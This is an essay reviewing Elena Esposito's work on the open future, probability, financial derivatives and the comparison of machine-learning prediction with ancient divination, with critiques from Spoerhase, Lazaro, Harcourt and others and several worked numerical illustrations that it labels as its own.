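# Elena Esposito on prediction, the open future and algorithmic divination

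## Probability, finance and the open future, 2007 to 2011

Elena Esposito, an Italian sociologist at the universities of Bielefeld and Bologna, studies how societies deal with a future they cannot know. In her recent work she argues that machine-learning forecasts differ in kind from the probability calculations that modern societies have used since the eighteenth century, and that in some respects they resemble divination by omens and oracles. That argument rests on two earlier books. *Die Fiktion der wahrscheinlichen Realität* ("The Fiction of Probable Reality", 2007) is about what people can learn from a probability. *The Future of Futures* (2011) is about money, derivatives and the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008.

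In both books, Esposito uses the systems theory of the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann (1927–1998), who described modern society as a collection of separate systems of communication, such as the economy, science, law and politics. Her argument depends on only one part of this theory, the idea that anyone who describes or predicts society does so from inside it, so the description can change what it describes.

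### A future that does not exist yet

Esposito calls a future open when it does not yet exist and people's own actions will help to make it. Next year's election is open in this sense, because it has no result yet and those who wonder about it can help to decide it by voting. Augustine's "things to come" were more like the result of yesterday's election to someone who has not heard it. God could see them from eternity, but humans could not because their sight is limited.

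Esposito, Hofmann and Coloni (2024), in *Can a Predicted Future Still Be an Open Future?*, use Aristotle's sea battle to contrast premodern and modern approaches to the future. Aristotle held that there must either be a battle tomorrow or not be one, but that the battle itself is contingent, meaning neither necessary nor impossible. In their account, premodern people could do little except admit that they did not know or ask an oracle, whereas modern people ask whether to risk making the battle happen.

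This reading of Aristotle is a little too neat, because he remarks in the same chapter of *De Interpretatione* that nobody would need to deliberate if everything came about by necessity. Greek admirals also decided which battles to fight. But the contrast only has to hold for how a whole society treats the future, and for that Esposito relies on the historian Reinhart Koselleck. In essays collected in 1979 as *Vergangene Zukunft* ("Futures Past"), Koselleck argued that in the second half of the eighteenth century Europeans stopped expecting the future to resemble what they had experienced. In his account, they could no longer learn from history what to do, but they could now plan the future because nothing had fixed it.

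Luhmann supplied the vocabulary in his essay "The Future Cannot Begin" (1976). The *present future* is the future as people now imagine, expect or calculate it. The *future present* is the state of affairs that will actually exist at the later date. People only ever have the first to work with, and the second need not match it. (The essay's title makes a related point: a future that had begun would simply be a present.)

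Prediction gets difficult because expectations about the future affect what happens. In *Open Future*, a short undated essay, Esposito gives the example of a commodity whose price everyone expects to rise. Buyers who foresee the rise may switch to substitutes, and then the price falls. Or speculators may buy heavily, and then it rises further than anyone forecast. The expectation affects the price in both cases, but nobody could have known in advance in which direction.

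Buyers and speculators are engaged here in *second-order observation*, the cybernetician Heinz von Foerster's term for observing how other observers see the world. A trader who studies the price of wheat learns more about what other people think of wheat than about wheat itself. Esposito and colleagues find the same habit throughout modern society. Scientists read publications to see how other scientists see things, and politicians watch public opinion to see how the public sees them. If everyone decides by watching everyone else decide, the future depends on choices that nobody has made yet, which more data about the present will not reveal.

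### What a probability measures

In her 2007 book, Esposito argues that the calculus of probabilities helps people act sensibly under uncertainty. The mathematics of Pascal and Fermat appeared within a few decades of the modern novel, for which her example is Madame de Lafayette's *La Princesse de Clèves* (1678). She thinks this was no accident, because both were responses to the uncertainty of the baroque age, and both offered an orderly invented world with which people could compare the real one. This is why she uses the phrase "probabilistic fiction". Someone who confuses a novel with reality, as Don Quixote did, seems naive, but hardly anyone thinks the same of a person who calls an event "objectively probable".

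In *Entscheidung als notwendige Fiktion*, the economist Birger Priddat (2017) summarizes the fictional future of a probability model as one from which the modeller has removed observers' reactions to one another. This tidy present future (the future as imagined now) stands in for the future present (what will actually be the case when that time comes).

The 2024 article makes this point more plainly with the example of a 37% forecast, which measures how much observers know and don't know, given the information they have today. The event itself will either happen (1) or not (0). Probability in this sense does not predict the future, and Esposito considers that its strength, because probability lets people make decisions that others will recognize as reasonable.

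Suppose a merchant has a 37% chance of losing a cargo worth 100,000 and can insure it for 30,000. (This example is not Esposito's.) The average loss is 37,000, so he buys the policy. The ship then comes home safely, and he has spent 30,000 on insurance he didn't need. He can still say that he chose well given what anyone knew at the time, and he knew beforehand that he would be able to say so. For Esposito and colleagues, the prediction failed in such a case, but the decision is still justified.

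This defence is weaker when the possible loss is a catastrophe, such as a poisoned river or an uncontrolled epidemic. No later payment can compensate for the loss, and "we calculated correctly" will not satisfy the people who have to live with it. Luhmann spoke of anticipating a later re-valuation, meaning that the people deciding already know that everyone, themselves included, will condemn the decision if it goes wrong. Esposito and her co-authors connect this with the precautionary principle and with concern for future generations. In both, people try to take the future present into account although they cannot observe it.

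A decision theorist might reply that the calculation still works if one enters a large enough number for the loss. That seems right, but it doesn't refute their point, because they are describing a social excuse and when it stops working. A stronger objection is that the excuse may never have worked as smoothly as they suggest. People also blame unlucky decision makers for small losses, so the difference between an ordinary loss and a catastrophe looks like one of degree.

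The sharpest attack on the 2007 book came within months, in Carlos Spoerhase's review *Eine verpasste Chance* ("A Missed Opportunity", 2007). Spoerhase complained that Esposito asserts a kinship between the novel and probability without showing it, using phrases like "it was no coincidence" in place of historical evidence. He also found that she relies one-sidedly on the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who treated probability as a degree of belief, and neglects the rival view that it is a frequency in the world.

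Spoerhase disputes one of Esposito's examples, in which a hungry guest orders half a chicken and gets an empty plate, while his neighbour gets a whole chicken. Statistically, each has had half. Esposito uses the example to show how remote the calculated world is from the one people live in. Spoerhase answers that a probability of 0.5 never entitled anyone to expect half a chicken. On the frequency view, it gives the guest no ground for certainty about this meal, and on de Finetti's view it means only that he rates his chances as even, so neither view makes the probability a fiction.

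He is right about the word, and the objection applies beyond the example of the chicken. If it rained on about 37 in every 100 days for which a weather service gave a 37% chance of rain, the service knew something about the weather as well as about its own ignorance. So the claim that a forecast measures *only* what observers know is too strong. But on either view of probability, a 37% chance does not settle whether it will rain on a particular day, and a forecast made today may leave out how people will react to it. Her account of finance depends on the second point.

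Priddat takes the opposite side from Spoerhase. He calls the distinction between present future and future present the "Esposito theorem" and thinks economists keep forgetting it. When told that something has an 80% chance, they treat it as almost certain. He argues that forecasts are less accurate than people want but make it possible to decide at all. But he refers readers to a 2002 study by the literary scholar Rüdiger Campe for the history and a more detailed account of the link between probability and narrative, so Spoerhase's complaint about missing evidence stands.

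### Money, derivatives and neutralized risk

The open future is a source of anxiety, but people can also trade on it. *The Future of Futures* (2011) starts from money, and Esposito condensed the book's argument the same year in an article, *Using the Future in the Present*. Unlike a sack of grain, which meets a need for grain, money can meet needs that its owners cannot yet name, so it lets them wait and find out what they need. The economist G. L. S. Shackle called it a "medium of deferment and of search". Nobody ever has enough money, because there is no limit to what one might turn out to need.

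Credit takes this further. A borrower promises part of her future income in exchange for money today, and uses it to build a business that would not otherwise have existed and that, if all goes well, repays the loan. In *Temporal Markets*, Esposito (2016) recalls the medieval complaint that a lender sells time, which belongs to God. She more or less agrees that lenders sell time, but does not condemn them for it.

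Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as a share or a harvest. An option, for example, gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price on a later date. Most derivatives end without anyone delivering anything. In Esposito's account, the parties are trading exposure to risk and, through it, the future itself, since the option holder fixes a price today but remains free to decide later whether to buy.

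To trade risk, people need a price for it. The formula that Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973 gives an option's price from a few quantities. The most important is volatility, a measure of how much the share price moves. Esposito admires the fact that people can use the formula without claiming to know the future, since it requires no opinion on whether the share will go up or down.

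Structured finance extended the method to whole portfolios. Banks pooled mortgages and other debts and sold investors the income from the pool (securitization), then pooled the resulting securities and sold those in turn. The builders of the risk models said that an investor could be covered whatever happened by diversifying, hedging and offsetting one position against another. Risk would remain but would no longer be risky, and Esposito calls it "neutralized". Traditional credit had relied on one future course that a lender had checked and found plausible, whereas structured finance drew on all the possible courses at once, which is why lenders felt able to lend to people with no job, income or assets.

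### Why the models missed their own future

The Black–Scholes formula worked for some years, and Esposito draws on the sociologist Donald MacKenzie to explain why. Its assumptions about markets were at first quite unrealistic, but as traders adopted it, prices moved towards those it predicted. This is *performativity*, the power of a prediction to change what it predicts. MacKenzie also described the reverse, counter-performativity. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management collapsed in 1998 after other investors copied its trades and so made its previously correct calculations wrong.

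Esposito thought MacKenzie's school had not made clear why performativity, where using a financial model makes markets behave more as it predicts, turns into counterperformativity, where using it makes them behave less as it predicts. She argues that risk models, however many scenarios they cover, cover only present futures, meaning futures as people imagine them now. The scenarios leave out the use of the model itself, which is always part of the past of the future that arrives. The models could therefore be right about every course events might have taken if nobody had built them, and still fail because people trusted them.

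Two loans show the mechanism. (This too is an illustration and not her example.) Each has a 10% chance of default. If the defaults are independent, the chance that both happen is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If the two borrowers always default together, it is 10%. In between, with a correlation ρ between the defaults, it is

0.01 + 0.09ρ.

A bank now sells a security that pays out unless both loans fail. The model treats the loans as independent, which gives a 1% risk that both fail. Because such securities look safe, investors want more of them, and banks lend to more and more similar borrowers, who all count on rising house prices to refinance. This lending pushes house prices up. When prices fall, the borrowers default together. At ρ = 0.5 the risk that both loans fail is 5.5%, about one in eighteen, although each loan on its own is as risky as before. The 1% estimate may have been accurate until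 people began to lend because of it.

Does this prove that a model *cannot* include its own effects? Not as a matter of logic. Suppose the modeller knows how lenders respond to the published risk, q, and that the correlation comes out at 1 − 10q, so that safer-looking securities attract more lending and tie the borrowers more tightly together. Then she can look for a figure that comes true once she has published it:

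q = 0.01 + 0.09(1 − 10q), which gives q ≈ 5.3%.

All of this depends on knowing how traders will respond to the model, and Esposito gives a reason to doubt that anyone can. In a 2013 article that appeared in Spanish as *Las estructuras de la incertidumbre* (2020), she argues that the most important information in a market is what participants expect of one another, and that they produce it only by acting, so nobody can collect it beforehand. Traders would watch the corrected model just as they had watched the first one. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will find the right response curve for a nervous market. But her claim is about how much people can learn, and it doesn't rule out calmer settings in which reactions are stable enough to estimate.

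Esposito sees signs that traders had partly grasped the problem. The Black–Scholes formula can be run backwards to find the volatility implied by an option's market price. This volatility should be the same for every option on the same share with the same expiry date, but options that pay out after a steep fall usually cost more than the formula predicts, a pattern known as the volatility skew. She takes this to mean that traders have stopped looking only at the futures in the models and have begun to consider that other people use models, and so to expect what the models rule out. She may be right, but a simpler explanation, which requires no second-order observation, is that the formula always understated how often prices crash and traders corrected for this.

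### Many futures, no open one

The book's best-known line is its verdict on the crisis, that people had "many futures, but no open future available". The many futures are the scenarios in the models and the incomes that borrowers and banks had already pledged, sold and resold. By 2008 these pledges had left no room for new decisions. Someone who owes her next ten years' earnings, for example, can decide little about those years. Luhmann had called such binding of the future "defuturization", a term that became important in Esposito's later work.

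Then banks stopped lending, and consumers put off buying because they expected prices to fall. After overusing the future, people now refused to use it, and that refusal also leaves fewer possibilities for later. In *Temporal Markets* she applies this idea to quantitative easing. When central banks create money to buy bonds, she argues, they put time back into the markets in the hope that somebody will use it. But they cannot make anybody do so, and some banks simply deposited the money at the central bank. She grants that the policy's success is hard to measure.

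Esposito's account describes a credit crunch very well, but it is incomplete as an explanation of the crisis. She maintains that the models were not mistaken and that the trouble came from people following them. A simpler explanation is that analysts misjudged how often mortgages fail together because they relied on data from years when American house prices were mostly rising. That error would have caused heavy losses even if no lender had ever reacted to a model. Probably both things happened, but Esposito does not say how much of the damage each caused, and she offers no measure of how open a future is that would help to find out.

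The organization scholar Alfred Kieser, in an endorsement on the publisher's page, praised the book for showing how financial futures open and close, and noted that it has no recipes for preventing the next crisis. Later writers argued mostly over its philosophy, and their arguments have little bearing on whether Esposito's account of the models is true. The finance theorist Suhail Malik, in *Ontology of Finance Redux* (2017), drew on Esposito for a theory in which pricing makes relations in time revisable. Conor Husbands, in *Esposito's temporality of finance* (2020), defended her idea that derivatives trade time against critics including the philosopher Ray Brassier. He assumes that the time relations in question arise within financial markets and that they remain revisable, and he admits that both premises are controversial. A reply, *Passive nihilism and ontotheology* (2021), welcomed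 the defence but objected that Esposito and Husbands both still treat "the world" as one all-encompassing domain, despite saying otherwise.

Muniesa and Doganova (2020), in *The time that money requires*, criticise two habits in the sociology of finance. Some scholars add expectations about an uncertain future to financial reasoning, and others accuse finance of negating the future in favour of the present. Esposito's theory of money belongs with the first group, and her verdict on the crisis sounds much like the second.

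Esposito has since put her central claim more cautiously. In 2011 she wrote that a model's predictions come true only by chance, which is hard to reconcile with the years when traders' use of Black–Scholes made prices fit the model. In *Predicted Uncertainty*, Esposito (2018) says instead that in turbulent times the models of structured finance may make the future less predictable than it would have been without them.

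## The comparison between algorithms and divination, 2013 to 2022

Esposito came to divination through finance. In *Zeit der Divination und Zeit des Risikos* (2011) ("The Time of Divination and the Time of Risk"), a lecture she gave in Erlangen, she argued that modern society turns more and more often to divinatory procedures. She meant financial markets and the internet rather than horoscopes, which even their readers hardly take seriously.

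Esposito wrote about the internet in *Digital prophecies and web intelligence* (2013), a chapter in the "Anticipating Machines" part of Routledge's *Privacy, Due Process and the Computational Turn*. She had cited this chapter in the Erlangen lecture, when it was still in preparation, alongside the technology writers Chris Anderson and Kevin Kelly. She used all three references to support her observation that people planning a new kind of web wanted to leave behind the linear logic of the Western tradition and look for analogies and correlations. They also expected, however vaguely, to deal with a higher intelligence that had a perfect memory. She did not yet discuss forecasts for individual customers or patients in the lecture.

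In another chapter published the same year, *Formen der Zirkularität in der Konstruktion der Zukunft*, Esposito (2013) wrote about finance. She argued that every modern forecast is also a prophecy, because people act on it once they know of it, and it becomes part of the world it was supposed to describe. She thought ancient diviners had allowed for this better than the builders of risk models did.

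### How divination worked

According to the Assyriologist Stefan Maul, advisers in the palaces of the ancient Near East regularly judged a royal plan's prospects by the colour and shape of a sheep's liver. Jacobus (2021), in a review of Maul's book on the subject, describes a specialist seer, the *bārû*, whose procedure differed from an ordinary sacrifice to feed the gods. The liver could show that the gods approved of a plan or rejected it. Wealthy clients brought a lamb, while poorer people could offer a bird, flour, oil or incense.

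According to Esposito, diviners assumed that a single order ran through all things. The four seasons corresponded to the four points of the compass, a country's history to its landscape, and a person's fate to the features of his body. Anyone who could read one small part of the world could therefore learn something about the rest of it, including the future. Diviners thought a liver could reveal the outcome of a military campaign because the two shared a pattern, not because the liver caused the outcome.

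Diviners read some signs in nature, such as the flight of birds, and produced others by heating a tortoise shell until it cracked or by throwing yarrow stalks. For diviners, Esposito explains, chance existed only from the limited human point of view, so a procedure whose result a modern observer would call random was a good way to reveal the hidden order. Strict rules kept them from reading whatever they liked into the cracks, and in China these rules developed into a kind of arithmetic and algebra of signs.

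In divination, the answer concerned one person's practical problem, and nobody expected it to hold for other cases. People were not troubled when two oracles contradicted each other, and they did not treat a failed prediction as evidence against the technique. When the Pythia at Delphi advised the Athenians to defend themselves with wooden walls, they had to work out whether she meant a palisade or their ships. Esposito points out that if they had guessed wrong, the fault would have been theirs and the oracle would still have been right.

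Esposito insists that divination was rational, because people with this picture of the world consulted signs to avoid acting arbitrarily. She follows the French historian Jean-Pierre Vernant on this point, and takes much of her material on Greece, Mesopotamia and China from his collection *Divination et rationalité* (1974).

### Prediction without explanation

By the time Esposito gave her Berlin lecture, *Future and uncertainty in the digital society* (2018), machine learning had become central to the comparison. Rebecca Kahn, a researcher at the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society, which helped to organize the event, published a response called *Omens and algorithms* (2018). According to Kahn, Esposito argued that scientists want to know why something happens, whereas diviners and the users of predictive algorithms want to know only what will happen and what to do about it. People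 in the ancient world wanted to know when to plant or go to war, and people today may want to know which payments are fraudulent.

Esposito developed this more fully in a 2022 book on algorithms. She uses "algorithmic prediction" for machine-learning forecasts that draw on patterns in large data sets to give a result for a particular person or case, and she contrasts it with statistics. A statistician starts with a hypothesis and tests it on a sample that represents the population. The finding, such as an average of 1.4 children, adds to general knowledge but doesn't describe any particular person. The builder of a predictive system starts with whatever data exist, mostly collected for other purposes. A program that recommends medical procedures, for example, may use credit histories and shopping habits as well as patients' records. The system searches the data for patterns, and its builder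 judges it by how accurately it predicts new cases, without needing to know why the patterns hold.

Both fields use almost the same mathematical tools, as Esposito says, so the difference lies in what people want from the tools. She adopts the statistician Galit Shmueli's point that a model can explain well but predict badly. For example, before the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, economists and government agencies relied on the capital asset pricing model, which relates the return on an investment to its market risk. They had judged the model by its explanatory power, but its predictive power turned out to be far lower.

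Parts of this contrast are overdrawn. Esposito writes that algorithms take in all the data they can reach, without anyone correcting or selecting the records. But engineers work hard to clean data, and someone has to choose what the system should predict. Later in the same chapter she says that every data set depends on human decisions, which is right but weakens the contrast. She also holds that what an algorithm learns applies only to the setting of its training. Her example is a program that answers questions about drapes in a picture by looking for a bed, because the drapes in its training pictures hung in bedrooms. Her claim fits the narrow systems of the 2010s well, but it fits today's general-purpose models less well, since they can discuss drapes, beds and textiles in many settings.

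People debated whether prediction needs explanation long before computers existed. In *Algorithmic Divination* (2023), Christophe Lazaro, a professor of law and society at Louvain, returns to Cicero's dialogue *On Divination*, written in 44 BC. Cicero has his brother Quintus argue that people should look at the results of divination rather than its causes. Quintus says that frogs give warning of rain, though nobody can tell how they do it. He thinks it is enough that diviners have watched signs and recorded outcomes for ages. Lazaro finds nearly the same words in a 2013 handbook by Eric Siegel, a promoter of predictive analytics, who holds that "prediction trumps explanation".

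Marcus, who speaks for the sceptics in the dialogue, asks how a cleft in a liver could be connected to the discovery of a treasure. He also asks how the soothsayers agreed on which cleft meant danger and which meant profit, and how long they had observed livers to find out. He accepts that doctors can foretell the course of a disease from the pulse, because reason can trace those signs to natural causes.

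His question about the observations matters more for the comparison than his demand for causes. A machine-learning team can hold back part of its data, have the system predict those cases and count the errors. Quintus, by contrast, had a long list of successes. Lazaro cites work by Ze Hong and Joseph Henrich, who argue that diviners really were trying to find out the facts, and that people overrated the results partly because failures went unreported. Unlike an oracle that is right whatever happens, a predictive system can learn from its mistakes, at least where somebody checks its errors. Esposito notes that algorithms learn from failed predictions but gives little weight to this difference from divination.

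Kahn draws a different contrast, writing that divination had to produce true outcomes to justify itself, whereas an algorithm only has to be accurate. Esposito's account of oracles contradicts the claim about divination, because in that account a failed prophecy showed only that somebody had misread it.

### A personal question and an obscure answer

Esposito argues that questions such as where to found a new city, when to sow or whether a marriage will succeed are closer to what people now ask of algorithms than to anything a statistician would try to answer. She borrows an example from Siegel, in which an ordinary forecast estimates how many ice cream cones people in Nebraska will buy next month, while predictive analytics identifies the individual Nebraskans most likely to be seen with one. Emily Rosamond's *The Future-Oracular* quotes Eric Schmidt, then the head of Google, who hoped in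 2007 that users would come to ask "What shall I do tomorrow?" and "What job shall I take?"

Oracles and neural networks are also alike in that their users cannot follow how they reach an answer, which Esposito calls opacity. She distinguishes a secret, which somebody is hiding, from a mystery, which humans by their nature cannot grasp. In the ancient world, opacity counted in an oracle's favour, because it showed that the answer came from an order above human understanding. Few engineers would treat opacity as a reason to recommend a model. They accept it because the model predicts well.

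Lazaro distinguishes three kinds of opacity in today's systems. Laypeople cannot read the code, specialists often cannot interpret what a model has learned, and companies keep their methods confidential. In Esposito's terms, confidential code is a secret, which a court could order the company to disclose. A trained network is closer to a mystery, but researchers can study it in ways nobody could study Apollo, by examining its internals, changing parts of it and watching what happens.

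Algorithms and divination can also both be performative, meaning that a prediction can help bring about what it predicts, as with the Black–Scholes formula. Oedipus fulfils the prophecy by trying to escape it. An online shop's algorithm predicts that a customer will want a product she has never heard of, the shop shows it to her, and she buys it. Esposito concludes that the algorithm helped to make the future it predicted.

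Lazaro adds a comparison that fits rather awkwardly with Esposito's earlier work. Quoting another author, he writes that data now have the function omens once had, which is to "immunize decision-making against failure". A bank that followed a score can defend its decision to critics, as could a king who followed a diviner's reading of a liver. But Esposito had already attributed this function to the calculus of probabilities in 2007. If people can use omens, probabilities and machine-learning scores alike to excuse a decision that turned out badly, this function does not distinguish algorithms from the statistics they are supposed to have left behind.

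### A score for one customer

Siegel describes his Nebraskans only as "most likely" to have an ice cream cone in hand, which casts doubt on the claim that algorithms have moved from averages to individuals. If a shop's system gives a customer a score of 0.8 and the system is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 customers with that score will buy, so the score is still a frequency in a group.

It also depends on the group. An invented shop has 200 customers, half of whom bought something last month. The table shows how many bought in each group.

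| | Regular customers | New customers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 45 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 70 of 100 |
| 40 and over | 25 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 30 of 100 |
| All | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 100 of 200 |

Anna is 32 and new to a shop. A model that uses only age puts the chance that someone like her buys at 0.7, one that uses only whether customers are new puts it at 0.3, and one that uses both facts puts it at 0.5. All three figures are correct, because the first describes customers her age, the second describes new customers, and the third describes new customers her age.

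Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and John Venn described it in the 1860s. One answer is to use the narrowest group available, which improves the predictions overall. The average squared error falls from 0.21 for either of the simple models to 0.17 for the model that uses both facts. But the more accurate model is less informative about Anna than the simple ones, because it rates her chances as even. If the shop keeps adding facts until the group contains only Anna, it has no past cases left to count. Machine learning avoids this by treating some people as more similar to her than others. What counts as similar depends on the model, so two models that are equally accurate overall can make different predictions about her.

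Lazaro describes how credit scoring that learns from an unequal past gives a worse score to an applicant who shares features with a group that lenders used to underserve than to a comparable applicant who does not. Kahn cites ProPublica's 2016 investigation, which found that crime-prediction software wrongly marked people of colour as likely future criminals at almost twice the rate for white people. Someone whom such a system marks wrongly is penalised for what other people with similar records did.

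Better data could push scores closer to 0 and 1, and a system whose scores were all 0 or 1 and always right would no longer be relying on averages. Some subjects are much further from that point than others. In 2020 the sociologist Matthew Salganik and a large group of co-authors published the results of a contest in which 160 teams tried to predict outcomes for several thousand American families, including the children's school grades and whether the family would face eviction. Researchers had followed the families since the children were born, yet the best entries did only slightly better than a simple model with four variables. The contest shows that detailed data about a life may not be enough to predict it, but it doesn't show where the limit lies, because methods have improved since then and a few thousand families is a small sample by the industry's standards.

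Esposito's own use of probability adds to the difficulty. The 37% forecast in her joint article of 2024 concerned observers' ignorance about one event, whereas in the 2022 book statistics is about averages. If a probability can express ignorance about a single case, as de Finetti held, individual forecasts are much older than machine learning. But machine learning's forecasts are also about groups if a probability can only describe frequencies in groups. She comes close to admitting the first possibility in an endnote that groups Bayesian probability, which dates from the eighteenth century, with machine learning as methods for events that cannot be repeated.

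Her claim is much more convincing as a description of what people do with the scores. A forecast of ice cream sales in Nebraska helps a manufacturer decide how much to make. A list of names lets a company treat each Nebraskan differently, and the people on the list experience the score as a judgement about themselves. The groups have also become harder to name, which makes it harder to object to being placed in one. A customer can object if a shop holds her age against her, but it is much harder to object to being grouped with everyone who resembles her in several hundred small ways. Esposito is also usually careful not to make the larger claim in her own voice. In the abstract of a talk at Aix-Marseille, she says that predictive algorithms "promise to know the future in advance", and in the book she notes that, strictly speaking, machine learning only extracts patterns from data.

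### Whether the diviners' future was fixed

Despite these similarities, Esposito sees one basic difference, which concerns time. Diviners could hope to learn the future because they assumed it already had a structure, which the gods saw from eternity. The open future of modern society has no such structure, so not even a god could see it. As Kahn reports from the Berlin lecture, an algorithm can therefore reach only a present future. On this view, the promoters of predictive algorithms have adopted the diviners' ambition to know the future without the belief in a structured future that made it reasonable.

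The Stoic theory behind Quintus's speeches fits this description. In a passage that Lazaro quotes, Quintus says that time unwinds like a cable and "creates nothing new". In this theory, only a god can know the whole chain of causes, so humans have to rely on signs instead.

Mesopotamia fits much less well. Maul (2007) writes that people there hardly ever considered the outcome revealed by a sign irrevocable, and that they could pray to change it. They also had rituals for averting a foretold evil, called *namburbi*, roughly "its undoing". The reading of livers is also a poor fit, because a king who asked the gods whether they approved of his plan could drop it if they did not. Neither the question nor the ritual would have had much point if the result had been settled from eternity. A Babylonian omen seems to have been more like a provisional verdict, which the gods might reconsider, than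 a glimpse of the future.

Esposito acknowledges this in an endnote to the 2022 book, where she says, citing Maul, that omens were warnings and that people could use them to change the future to their advantage. She adds that everything still followed a divine order that left no room for chance. Her German chapter of 2013 contains the same tension. She reports from E. E. Evans-Pritchard's study of the Azande in central Africa that human action can change the conditions of the future, but then writes that the future is fixed all the same. It would have been simpler to say that diviners in different societies believed different things. Her evidence for gods who live in eternity is Greek and Latin, and one of the two works she cites for it is a study of Albert the Great, a thirteenth-century Christian theologian.

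The contrast holds only in a weaker form. Babylonians thought that the gods decided what would happen and might change their minds, while modern people think that it depends on many human decisions and on chance. This difference supports Esposito's view that more data about the present will not reveal what people have yet to decide. But the future is open in both the Babylonian and the modern view. Hospitals and police forces use algorithms as the Babylonians used omens, hoping for a warning in time to prevent the event. In this respect omens resemble algorithmic prediction more closely than Esposito's argument requires, and the difference she calls basic is too weak for her purpose.

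Lazaro is warier of such generalizations. He thinks divinatory practices are too varied to treat as one kind of thing, and he mostly keeps to Cicero's world. He too contrasts the Stoics' fixed fate with the present, but he describes the present differently. In his account, the users of predictive systems see life as pure contingency, full of unexpected dangers and opportunities, and they want to know about improbable events in time to act before they happen. This is preemption, which means acting now on a predicted event in a way that removes some future possibilities. Lazaro connects it with the defuturization that Esposito suspected in financial risk techniques. He adds that the harm diviners did stayed mostly within families and small communities, whereas companies and states apply predictive systems to whole populations.

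## How algorithmic prediction can narrow the future, 2018 to 2022

Esposito thinks that algorithmic prediction can leave people with fewer possibilities than they had before, even when the predictions come true. This can happen even though a customer can ignore a recommendation, just as a king could avert a bad omen. She argues this in the second half of *The Future of Prediction*, a chapter of her 2022 book *Artificial Communication*, starting from the claim that algorithms "manufacture" the future they anticipate.

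Esposito's main example is again the online shop, whose system picks a product to show a customer by comparing her past purchases with those of similar people. Whether she buys it or refuses, her response becomes data for the next prediction, and after a refusal the system ranks such products lower for people like her. Esposito describes this loop in the words of the philosopher Andy Clark, who holds that prediction error can be reduced either by "altering predictions to fit the world" or by "altering the world to fit the predictions". The shop's system does the first when the customer refuses a product and the second when its recommendation leads her to buy. Esposito concludes that the system did not foresee anything, because the customer would not have bought the product without the recommendation.

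That last step is too quick, because a recommendation may cause only some of the purchases it correctly predicts. Suppose a shop recommends a novel to 1,000 customers and 80 buy it, while 70 of 1,000 similar customers buy it without a recommendation. (The numbers here and in the examples below are invented.) The system was right about 80 people, but the recommendation produced only about 10 of the sales. Esposito herself notes that such systems mostly target people who were already interested. The extent to which a shop manufactures the future therefore varies, and the shop can measure it by withholding recommendations from some customers.

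### Correct predictions that do harm

Another shop can show each visitor either a thriller or a book of poems. Its system estimates that 10% of visitors would buy the thriller and 5% the poems, but 15% would buy the poems if they saw them. The shop shows everyone the thriller, 10% buy it, and the estimate for the thriller proves right day after day. Because no visitor sees the poems, the shop never discovers that its estimate for them is too low. Esposito calls this *second-order blindness*, a situation in which using the system has removed the evidence that would have shown its mistake.

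In this case the data confirm a bad policy because they are incomplete. A system's output can also get into the data directly. Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of influenza from people's searches, did well at first and then failed. Esposito cites researchers who blamed the failure partly on Google's own search suggestions, which had begun to offer flu-related queries to people who did not have flu.

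People's reactions can also defeat a prediction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a traffic service that forecasts an empty road, which drivers then fill. The consequences can be much worse when people are trying to get around a security measure. The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt (2006), in *Muslim Profiles Post 9/11*, writes that after American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, hijackings fell sharply, but bombings, assassinations and hostage-takings rose by proportionally more.

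Preemption does a different kind of harm. Police who watch a man because of his risk score restrict what he can do, but also restrict themselves, since the officers watching him cannot be somewhere else. If the crimes then happen elsewhere, Esposito writes, "one will be watching the wrong people". Preemption also makes the prediction hard to check. If the man commits no crime, nobody can tell whether the surveillance stopped him or the score was wrong. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) describes the same difficulty with epidemics, where a forecast may later look mistaken because the authorities acted on it.

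The whole purpose of a forecast is often to help prevent some futures, such as an epidemic, so Esposito cannot count every lost possibility as a harm. She needs a further reason in each case, for instance that a preventive measure was applied to the wrong person or that nobody can undo it.

### Harcourt's argument about policing

Esposito bases her claim that accurate predictions can make matters worse mainly on Harcourt's book *Against Prediction* (2007), which argues against profiling in criminal justice. His argument can be illustrated with two groups, A and B, of 1,000 members each. In A, 100 members commit one offence each a year, and in B, 50 do. Police check 100 people chosen at random from each group, and so expect to catch 10 offenders in A and 5 in B.

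Since checks in A succeed twice as often, the police move 50 of B's checks to A. This deters only 5 offences in A, because people there have few other ways to earn a living, but B's members notice that there are fewer checks and commit 15 more offences. The last row of the table shows what happens if the police also move the other 50 checks and both groups keep responding at the same rate.

| Checks in A and B | Offences in A | Offences in B | All offences | Expected detections |
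|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 100 | 50 | 150 | 15 |
| 150 and 50 | 95 | 65 | 160 | 17.5 |
| 200 and 0 | 90 | 80 | 170 | 18 |

At every stage a check in A is more likely to find an offender than a check in B, so officers who go by their success rate will keep moving checks to A until none are left in B. By then crime has risen by 20 offences, although the police make more detections, and they no longer have any data about B.

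The result depends on what Harcourt calls the elasticity of offending to policing, the percentage change in offences divided by the percentage change in policing. Here it is −0.1 in A (50% more checks, 5% fewer offences) and −0.6 in B. Because A starts with twice as many offences, moving checks there raises crime only if B is more than twice as responsive as A. Chalfin and McCrary studied American cities from 1960 to 2010 and estimated that the elasticity of overall crime, weighted by its cost, with respect to police numbers was about −0.5. If both groups responded to checks at that rate, moving the first 50 would prevent 25 offences in A and add 12.5 in B, so profiling would reduce crime.

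The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *Harcourt contra divinationem* ("Harcourt against divination", 2007), thinks group size also matters, because a small rise in offending among a large majority adds up to many offences. But if the police start by checking the same proportion of each group, taking away 50 checks is a smaller proportional cut for a large majority. For small changes, the two effects cancel, and only the offending rates and the elasticities matter.

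As Harcourt acknowledges, nobody knows how the elasticities of the groups that police actually profile compare. Shalizi infers that there is no reason to think profiling helps in any controversial case, but by the same reasoning there is no reason to think it raises crime. Esposito mentions in an endnote that gun violence in Chicago surged after 2015 even though the city was using an algorithm to list people likely to be involved in shootings, but the surge could have had many causes.

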